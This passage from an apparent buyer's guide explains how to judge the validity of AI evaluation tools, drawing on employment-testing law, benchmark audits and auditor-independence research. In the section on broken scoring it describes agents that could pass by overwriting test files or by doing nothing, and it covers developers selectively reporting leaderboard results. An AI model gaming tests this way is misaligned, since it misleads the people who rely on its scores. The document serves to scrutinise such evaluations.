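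The agencies that enforced these rules, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice, then jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which set out what evidence of validity they would accept. An employer needs to validate a selection procedure only if the procedure has an adverse impact, which the agencies generally infer when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If real applicants fared like the bank's paired CVs, with selection rates of 60 and 40 per cent, the ratio would be 67 per cent, and the bank would have to justify the model.

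Three types of study can provide evidence that a test score is valid. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict important parts of job performance. A content study shows that the test is a representative sample of the work. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic the job requires.

Section 1607.9, headed "No assumption of validity", lists what employers can't offer in place of evidence that a test is valid. The agencies ruled out the reputation of a test, its author or its publisher, along with its name or label, promotional literature, figures on how often people use it, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers and consultants. Most of these also appear in the marketing of AI evaluation tools. "Fairness Score" is a label, "trusted by 500 companies" is a figure on use, and a founder's years at a famous laboratory are a credential. "NIST-aligned" is weaker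 than an appeal to the author's reputation, because NIST didn't write the test. The agencies said that careful development under professional standards makes validity more probable, but they did not accept professional supervision as a substitute for documented evidence.

A small employer can't run its own study of every test, so section 1607.7 sets out when it may rely on someone else's. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid, and job analyses must show that people in the job studied and in the employer's own job do substantially the same major work. The study should also examine fairness for each group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market, unless the employer can't feasibly run that check itself. If some other difference between the two settings is likely to change the result, the employer may not rely on the study. Publishers have a professional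 obligation to supply evidence of validity, but the employer remains responsible, and the agencies advised employers to make sure before buying a test that the evidence exists and that the publisher will provide it.

An AI buyer can use the same conditions. A hospital in Poland that wants to screen nurses' applications should ask whether the vendor validated its fairness test on models doing that task, in Polish, with the groups who apply there. It should also ask about the model's version and instructions, since a difference in either could invalidate the comparison. Under the EEOC text, a study has no fixed expiry date, but employers should consider how the job and the labour market have changed. An AI tool's judge model may change every few months, so a vendor's study can go out of date much sooner.

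### Where the Guidelines stand in December 2026

The legal position of the Guidelines has weakened considerably this year. The chair of the EEOC asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the commission's approach to disparate impact (when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group) was constitutional. In an opinion of 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered that it was not, and that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the job discrimination part of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the office found that the demand for validation studies conflicts with the defence Title VII gives employers. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the office also calls the validation process "incomprehensible" and would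 presume that standard practices such as aptitude tests are legitimate until somebody proves otherwise.

The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). But agencies have acted on it. In July the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, while still requiring federal hiring practices to be job-related and professionally developed. The law firm NT Lakis noted that the rule took effect on 31 July and that the EEOC's version of the Guidelines remained valid for private employers.

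The EEOC plans to withdraw that version too. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists the commission's target dates as November 2026 for issuing a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. The record-keeping requirements are being handled separately and more slowly, and DirectEmployers (2026) reported that a White House office had just extended their approval to June 2029. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission later sent the rescission to the White House for review. By early December no final rule had appeared.

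Even if the Guidelines were rescinded, Title VII would still require an employer to prove that a test with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The National Law Review article calls it an open question whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' principles to judge that proof.

Little of this changes the advice for someone choosing an AI evaluation tool. The Guidelines cover procedures employers use to make employment decisions, so they never applied to most tools that test AI systems. A vendor who advertised compliance with them would be borrowing authority from a document the government is abandoning. The dispute is about what the law may demand of employers and who must prove what in court. Section 1607.9 is still a useful list for buyers, whether or not it has legal force.

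### What a good validation report contains

The kinds of evidence that psychologists argued over translate fairly directly into documents a buyer can ask for.

| Evidence | What a good report contains | What often stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A definition of the construct, the method for choosing items, and experts' views on what is missing | A mapping table or a long list of categories |
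| Scoring | The rubric, the judge model's version, and a comparison with trained people on a sample of answers | "Scored by a leading AI model" |
| Internal structure | Results for every item, and an analysis of which items go together | One overall score, or the number of items |
| Relation to other measures | Correlations with a different kind of test of the same construct, and with tests of other constructs | Agreement with a very similar benchmark |
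| Prediction of behaviour in use | Scores from before deployment set against failures found afterwards | A customer's success story |
| Consequences | What people did with the scores, and whom wrong passes and wrong failures harmed | A statement of the company's values |

Simple controls can expose faults in the tasks and the scoring. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline booking tasks. A vendor who ran that control would know that a score of 38 per cent on those tasks is not evidence of ability.

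Internal structure matters because combining items into one score assumes that they measure the same thing. Suppose a safety test has 50 items on weapons and 50 on medical advice. Model A passes 48 of the weapons items and 22 of the medical ones, while Model B passes 22 and 48. Both score 70, so a clinic comparing their overall scores couldn't tell that Model B did much better on medical advice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that the *Standards* ask for evidence of internal structure when a single score is supposed to summarise ability. One method is factor analysis, which looks for groups of items on which the same models tend to do well or badly. If the weapons and medical items form two separate groups, the vendor should report two scores.

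Nobody can check this from total scores. Individual results also reveal bad items, such as a question that weak models pass and strong ones fail, which often means the answer key is wrong. Every test run produces these results, but developers usually discard them after calculating the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Vendors can therefore hardly object that releasing such data is impractical, though they may reasonably keep some items private so that developers can't train on them.

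Evidence of prediction is harder to get and easier to exaggerate. Several warnings in the EEOC text's technical standards apply to AI with little change. The test scores must not influence whoever rates the real-world outcome, which is why the typists' scores went into a drawer. Statistical significance is not enough. With 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.1 is highly significant, but the score accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the outcome. A vendor who compares 40 test scores with 20 kinds of incident will find some impressive correlations by chance, so a buyer should ask how many comparisons the vendor made.

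The agencies also distinguished between using a test to pass or fail people and using it to rank them, because evidence that supports a pass mark may not support a ranking. For example, a study might show that chatbots scoring below 60 cause many more complaints than those scoring above 60. That would be a good reason to reject a chatbot that scored 45, but no reason to prefer one that scored 92 to one that scored 91.

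Vendors seem least likely to collect evidence about consequences, partly because consequences appear only after people have used the scores. If a developer raises a refusal rate like AIR-Bench's by making the model refuse harmless requests, the score won't show that users with those requests now get no answer. A vendor can at least report how models changed after their developers began trying to score well on the test.

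I don't expect any current tool to supply all six kinds of evidence, and audits have found that even well-known benchmarks often lack basic ones. How much evidence a buyer needs depends on the conclusion it wants to draw.

### "This chatbot scored 92, so it is safe to deploy"

Kane's method breaks this sentence into the inferences behind it. Suppose a health insurer wants a chatbot for its customers. A vendor sends the chatbot 500 prompts, and a judge model passes 460 of the answers, or 92 per cent. The insurer has to make four inferences to get from those answers to the decision to deploy.

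The scoring inference is the step from the answers to the score. It assumes that the rubric describes safe answers and that the judge model applies it properly. If nurses reread the 460 passed answers and found 46 of them unsafe, the score would fall to 83.

Generalisation is the inference from the score on these 500 prompts to the score on all the prompts the vendor might equally well have used. If the 500 were a random sample of independent prompts, the usual margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points either way. But vendors often write a few dozen prompts and have a language model reword them. If the 500 consist of 50 originals in ten versions each, and all ten versions of an original always pass or fail together, the vendor has only 50 independent results and the margin is about 7.5 points.

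Extrapolation from test prompts to real customers is probably the weakest step here. Customers write long, confused messages and ask follow-up questions, and some are frightened. Many tools use a language model to play the customer, which is cheaper but adds errors. *Measurement Without Validity* describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulated shoppers were also unusually polite and asked more questions than real people did. The agents did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. These figures come from retail tasks and may not carry over to health insurance, but an insurer has good reason to run a small trial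 with its own customers.

The last inference runs from expected behaviour to the decision. Say the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day, and 1 per cent of them raise the sort of problem the test covers. If the failure rate of 8 per cent holds, the chatbot will give 16 bad answers a day. Sixteen rude replies might be tolerable, but telling 16 customers that their chest pain can wait would not be. The insurer also needs to know how often its human staff make such mistakes and whether anyone would notice a bad answer in time to correct it, neither of which is in a test score.

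*Measurement Without Validity* proposes multiplying the losses at successive stages of an evaluation. If the tasks lose 30 per cent of the "valid signal", the simulated users 20 per cent and the judge 25 per cent, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 leaves 42 per cent. The paper calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. Buyers shouldn't take the percentages literally, because there is no agreed way to measure how much validity a stage loses, but the warning that several moderate faults can combine into a serious one is useful. Kane's approach doesn't need the multiplication, because if the extrapolation fails, so does the conclusion, however good the scoring was.

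The vendor could also make a smaller claim, such as "A judge model passed 460 of 500 answers to these prompts on 3 March." That claim needs evidence only about the scoring. It is less useful in a brochure, but the insurer could rely on it and work out the other three steps itself.

### Do methods made for people apply to AI models?

Some researchers will object that psychologists designed all this for human beings. For the statistics, this is a serious objection. A million people may take a school test, but each dataset in OpenEval covers only 11 to 252 models, and many models are closely related, with overlapping training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* concedes that existing psychometric methods face small samples of models, violated assumptions and populations that shift as AI develops. A factor analysis of 11 related models could produce a clear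 pattern that disappears when the next model is added.

The constructs may not carry over from people to models either. A person who passes a medical exam can almost certainly follow a simple instruction, because in people these abilities go together, but a model may pass the exam and still fail to follow the instruction. A few lines of instructions can also change a model's behaviour, so it is less clear than with a person that there is a stable trait to measure.

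But these difficulties weaken the vendor's claim at least as much as they weaken the demand for evidence. If abilities don't go together in models as they do in people, a high exam score supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a student, and the vendor needs more evidence to conclude from a score of 92 that the chatbot is safe. Kane's questions about the chatbot assumed nothing about whether it has a mind, so they would apply equally to a smoke alarm.

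Testers can also run experiments on models that no psychologist could run on people. They can ask the same model the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, change one name on a CV and hold everything else fixed, or train a copy to be biased. These experiments come closer to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues wanted than most human testing has.

Psychology has not always met its own standard either. *Validity in Psychological Tests* cites Schimmack's 2021 argument that the field faces a validity crisis because so many of its instruments lack good evidence. So when a vendor gives a chatbot a well-known psychology questionnaire, the questionnaire may not be valid even for people. The buyer should first ask for evidence that it works for people, and then for separate evidence that it works for chatbots.

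## What audits of AI benchmarks have found

Most published AI benchmarks come with much less evidence than a good validation report would contain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Keywords and a language model first narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 522. A team of 29 specialists then read those papers, excluded the ones that didn't introduce a language model benchmark, and answered the same questions about each of the rest.

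Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. This was a low standard, since a paper could meet it by pointing out that its tasks came from real programming work.

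Only 16.0 per cent used a statistical test or reported a margin of error when comparing models. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, and one gets 88 per cent right and the other 85. If their results are independent, the margin of error on the gap is nearly 7 points either way, so the 3-point lead may be due to chance. *BetterBench* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most of the benchmarks neglected statistical significance.

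Bean and colleagues' percentages are less exact than they look. Two people reviewed each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52. The write-up also has at least one inconsistency, giving 42.6 per cent as the share of benchmarks that reused data from existing benchmarks, but later 38.2 per cent as the share that reused either benchmarks or human exams. The review covers only conference papers, so commercial tools and tests that companies publish on their own websites could be better or worse.

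Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, which also work as questions for a vendor:

1. Define the quality you are measuring, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that quality. A model may know an answer but lose the mark because it can't produce the required format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. In exams that ban calculators, the numbers make for easy arithmetic, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.
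4. If you reuse an older dataset, report its weaknesses.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when a model has seen test items during training. One precaution is to keep some items secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the wrong answers, to see whether models fail for the reason you expect.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the quality you named.

They applied the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They were less sure that a high score shows "logical reasoning". Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

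### Wrong answers and broken scoring

A benchmark without a definition may still give useful results. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. They used a checklist to assess whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability in question, and whether a passing mark means that it completed the task. Seven of the ten had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their marking, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

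| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by doing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers a program receives but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
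| WebArena, using websites | The marking ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

An agent that does nothing scored 38 per cent on τ-bench, as the previous section noted. An agent built on GPT-4o scored lower on the same tasks, at 35 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues examined only ten benchmarks and chose them partly for their popularity, so their results can't give an error rate for the whole field. But the individual faults they found don't depend on how the benchmarks were chosen, and anyone can check whether a benchmark gives credit to an agent that does nothing.

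Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, has a different problem: wrong answer keys, which may be partly a result of how its makers chose the questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 or so that stumped leading AI models went on to human reviewers. A question with a wrong answer key could pass this filter because models that answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

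Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong answer in the key, and a question is removed if a model's answer matches the key. The models solve 760 of the 950 sound questions, which leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions remain, because no model gives the wrong answer in the key. Faulty questions now make up 21 per cent of the set, up from 5 per cent, and the human reviewers have to find them.

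*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, all text-only, with exact answers that required several steps of reasoning. Of the official answers, 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. With a sample this small, the true error rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 10 to 25 per cent, and the rate may be quite different in history or biology.

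Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The 27 per cent accepted unchanged is too low an estimate of how much of the exam is sound. Some revisions corrected only the explanation attached to an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and the reviewers classed some questions as uncertain because they lacked the expertise to settle them.

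They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The two columns on the right cover only questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
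| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These figures suggest that roughly a quarter of the questions had a fault that affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, so the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the set. The gains of most other models lead to a similar estimate.

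Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its rivals, so the table shows no sign of favouritism. A subtler bias could come from the AI models that helped to flag suspicious questions and suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they relied on the models' suggestions, the corrected exam would favour answers that models already tend to give.

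OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping the best 500. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source software project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. Despite the careful review, OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

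At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In one, the tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Another task described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two more.

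The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks the engineers examined, all of which a strong model kept failing. Faults are likely to be common among such tasks. The audit shows that at least 16 per cent of all 500 tasks are faulty.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some of the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. If the 82 faulty tasks can't be solved without having seen them or their fixes, a model that hasn't seen them can't score above 83.6 per cent, and a higher score would suggest memorisation more than skill.

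The tests also accept some incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way. They also report that 24 per cent of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong. Accepting incorrect fixes and rejecting correct ones do not necessarily cancel out, because the two errors can affect different models.

OpenAI is not a neutral judge of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it created and competes on, but it published examples that any programmer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI uses the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

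### Scores that track something else

A benchmark with correct answers and sound marking can still measure the wrong quality. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. They measured general ability by combining scores from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Scores on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge correlated closely with this number, but scores on some tests of bias did not.

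This lets a developer pass off greater capability as greater safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Suppose a company's new model scores 75 on a truthfulness test and its old one scored 60. If models of the same general ability average 76, the company has no evidence that its safety work made a difference. A buyer may still benefit, because a model that knows more may tell customers fewer falsehoods. But the correlation is a reason to doubt that safety work caused the improvement, and a buyer can test that claim by asking for the scores of equally capable models.

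Later work has found the reverse problem, in which tests of supposedly the same ability disagree. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for test items related to a described use. They used it to compare models on questions about Hinduism. Some of the models that did best on a multiple-choice test came close to last when they had to complete a passage of text. The test format may have affected the scores more than the models' knowledge did. Campbell and Fiske designed their table of correlations to detect this kind of effect.

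The search tool also shows gaps in what benchmarks with broad labels cover. When Diddee and colleagues changed the programming language in a search from Python to Go, the number of relevant items fell sharply. A company that writes its software in Go could therefore buy the model with the best "programming" score and still know little about how well it will write Go. Ten specialists helped check the relevance of the search results, but a language model did much of the grading, so a buyer should read the items the tool finds.

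Other benchmarks remain in use after they stop distinguishing between models. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts could no longer separate several versions of GPT, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviewed more than 200 safety benchmarks in 2026, criticizes most of them, as it does AIR-Bench, for testing a model on its own rather than in use. This problem would remain even if a benchmark's scores were unrelated to general ability.

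### Selective reporting and hidden funding

Developers can also mislead with a sound test by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

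The number of attempts matters because every rating includes some luck. If all 27 versions were equally good, and random error moved each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The website's operators replied that any developer could submit private versions. That is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, but the highest rating would still be inflated by luck.

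Branford and Kraft quote an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, so a buyer who added up the published scores would not be rating any single model.

Funding can create a conflict of interest even if every published score is correct. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until o3 came out. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

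Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which seems too strong. They give no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a company that wants a hard mathematics test has to pay someone to write one. The secrecy did more damage than the payment, because readers who saw OpenAI's score couldn't take into account a financial interest they didn't know about. The contributing mathematicians would also have had reason to ask who was paying before they agreed to write problems.

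### When the audit is faulty

Auditors write code and make judgements too, and Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong with their own. They were auditing five safety benchmarks with two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which made ten cases. Their method was to edit test questions and see whether the scores changed when they should. Rewording a question or changing its layout shouldn't matter. Changing the meaning so that a different answer becomes correct usually should. They compared the two effects with a ratio:

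effect of changing the meaning ÷ effect of changing the wording or layout

The program used the larger of the wording and layout effects, or 0.01 if both were smaller. A high ratio suggests that the benchmark is more sensitive to meaning than to presentation.

When the team changed the labels on multiple-choice answers in two of the benchmarks, the scoring code ignored the new labels. The models' results looked perfectly steady only because the models never received the changes. An earlier check missed the error because it looked at a different part of the program.

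The software that read the models' answers also failed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it could interpret only 44 per cent of Qwen's responses and counted the rest as wrong. When a change in layout made Qwen write its answers differently, the number the software could read changed too, so the score could change even if Qwen's choices stayed the same.

A third kind of fault was scoring that broke the benchmarks' own rules. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the scoring program treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Mistral almost always preferred that sentence, so it scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness.

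ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, had a similar problem. The program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and fell back on a default answer. Changes to wording and layout therefore had an effect of exactly zero. Changing the meaning moved the score by 0.2, but only because the correct answer changed while the default did not. Dividing 0.2 by the minimum of 0.01 gives a high ratio of 20, even though the score barely depended on the model's output. Li and colleagues had introduced this fault while fixing the ignored labels.

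The fourth fault made the margins of error unreliable. The program estimated them by repeatedly drawing random samples of the original and edited questions separately, instead of sampling each edited question together with its original.

Finally, the team misinterpreted the ratio. BBQ, a test of social bias, checks whether a model's answer depends on the group a person belongs to. A fair model shouldn't change its answer when the group changes, so it gets a low ratio, which looks like a fault in the benchmark. Qwen's answers didn't change at all, but it got only 34 per cent of the three-option questions right, so it may have been guessing.

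None of the ten cases could reach the status that Li and colleagues call confirmatory, because it required six checks and two were still only proposals. The result is therefore not evidence about the benchmarks. They acknowledge this, and also warn that they studied only two models, with 200 questions per benchmark, and listed only faults they had met themselves. So the study shows that such faults happen, but not how often.

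Other audits also contain visible errors. The gains in Zhai and colleagues' main text don't always match their table. DeepSeek's gain, for example, is 10.79 points in the text and 11.50 in the table. The judge model in *Bench-2-CoP*, as noted earlier, probably mislabelled many exam questions. Neither error is a reason to ignore a whole audit, but a reader should put more trust in findings that are easy to check. A physicist can rework a disputed answer in an afternoon, whereas rechecking whether 445 papers justified their validity would take a team of specialists, who might well disagree.

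### What benchmark makers can reply

Benchmark makers do repair many of these defects. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam asked the public to report errors until March 2025 and removed those that people had correctly flagged. They also maintain a separate edition, HLE-Rolling, and released a new version of it on 17 September 2026. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into websites. The test had given credit for a certain database attack if a command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran, which made scores 32.5 per cent too high.

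The evidence supports this reply, within limits. SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version of SWE-bench, and it still had faults after three engineers had reviewed every task. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which it describes as "not perfect". A repaired benchmark is also a different test. Scale Labs says HLE-Rolling replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so a model could score lower on the new edition without having become worse. Vendors should therefore state which edition they used.

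Rankings sometimes survive a few bad questions, as makers may also argue, but not always. In the table for Humanity's Last Exam, no model overtakes another on the full set after corrections that changed about a quarter of the questions. That is good evidence for the ranking of those seven models. On the changed questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, so the ranking could shift for a buyer who cares about a subject where faults are common. The SWE-bench leaderboard, where many positions were wrong, is a clear counterexample to the makers' argument.

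A stable ranking doesn't help a buyer who uses a pass mark. If the mark were 40 per cent, only Gemini 3 Pro would pass the original exam, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 would also pass the corrected one. A buyer using the original exam would therefore reject two suitable models because of errors in its questions.

An imperfect test is often, but not always, better than none, since a buyer without a test may rely on advertising or a friend's opinion. SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new, according to OpenAI, and GSM8K still measures school mathematics reasonably well. But the airline test in τ-bench ranked an agent that does nothing above one that could book a flight. A buyer would have done better to ignore those scores and watch both agents handle a few bookings.

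## Fourth check: who validated the tool and how independent they were

OpenAI published the faults in a benchmark it had created, and a team at Alibaba corrected an exam that Alibaba's own models take. Readers can still use much of that work because they can check the disputed tasks and answers themselves. Buyers of a commercial tool often can't do this, because the vendor may keep its test items secret and few buyers have the staff to regrade hundreds of answers. They have to rely on the people who validated the tool, so they need to know how closely those people were tied to its maker.

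### Degrees of independence

A "third-party" evaluator may be less independent than the term suggests. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys an AI system. That definition would include an employee in another department of the same company, though they probably didn't have such a person in mind. A buyer learns more by asking whether the evaluators were outside the company or only outside the team.

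| Who did the study | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's maker | How the items, rubric and judge model work in detail | Bad results that the maker never published |
| A partner or funder | The same, with a second team's skills | A shared interest in a good result |
| A paid outside reviewer | Faults the maker overlooked | Gentle wording from a reviewer who hopes for more work |
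| An unpaid outsider with full access | Whether the secret items and raw results support the score | Ties other than money, or the maker's control over the text |
| Anyone replicating it from public data | Whether other people get the same numbers | Faults in whatever the maker keeps private |

Outsiders usually see less, so more distance isn't always better. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies assessing themselves benefit from their access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones. But it concluded that self-assessments are unlikely to be enough, since organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

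Replication has a different limit. If a completely independent university reran the insult-counting test on the bank's model, it would get 100 again. That result would be honest, but it would confirm only that the test is reliable.

A buyer can better decide how much to rely on a study by knowing how the reviewer was paid and what the reviewer saw. Payment includes anything of value the maker gave other than cash, and any further work the reviewer expects. The buyer also needs to know whether the reviewer saw the secret items, the raw answers and the judge model's instructions.

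The reviewer's right to publish matters because otherwise a vendor can commission several studies and release only the one it likes. Suppose a tool is worthless, and each study has a 20 per cent chance of making it look good by luck. If the vendor commissions five independent studies and can veto publication, the chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, even if every reviewer did nothing wrong.

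The choice of items can mislead in the same way. Suppose a judge model grades 500 answers and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who rechecks a random 100 should find about ten errors. But the vendor sends the reviewer 100 answers from a batch of 300 short, easy ones, of which the judge got only six wrong. The reviewer finds about two errors and truthfully reports 98 per cent agreement, although the rate for all 500 is 90 per cent.

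NIST has advice on independence for any vendor that cites its framework. Its playbook suggests that organisations check whether the people who test and oversee AI systems have the independence and resources to do so properly, and whether the testing process gives anyone an incentive to identify risks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

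They worked with the state regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. Those plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The remaining plants kept the old system.

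Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants were over the limit when auditors had reported them under it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down numbers that would pass.

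Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests the difference came from the rules rather than from a few dishonest auditors.

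The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the fixed fee. It also concerned a quantity that a technician can measure again with an instrument, and no such instrument exists for fairness. An AI vendor could still copy part of the design by letting an outsider draw a random sample of graded answers and having trained people regrade them. This would check the scoring, but not whether the test measures the right thing.

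AI audits normally work like the old Gujarat system. The company under review picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The Gujarat figures are a good reason to ask whether anyone rechecked the auditor's work, although a report isn't necessarily false because the company paid for it.

### Four prominent tools

People often present three different findings about a tool as one. Programmers can show that it runs correctly, meaning that it sends the prompts and adds up the scores as described, and download figures or a list of customers can show that it is widely used. Showing that its scores are valid for a particular purpose requires validation evidence.

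Four well-known products illustrate the difference:

- **AILuminate** is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics.
- **Petri**, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses one language model to draw another into risky situations and a judge model to score the conversations.
- **Inspect** is open-source software for building and running evaluations, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released in 2024.
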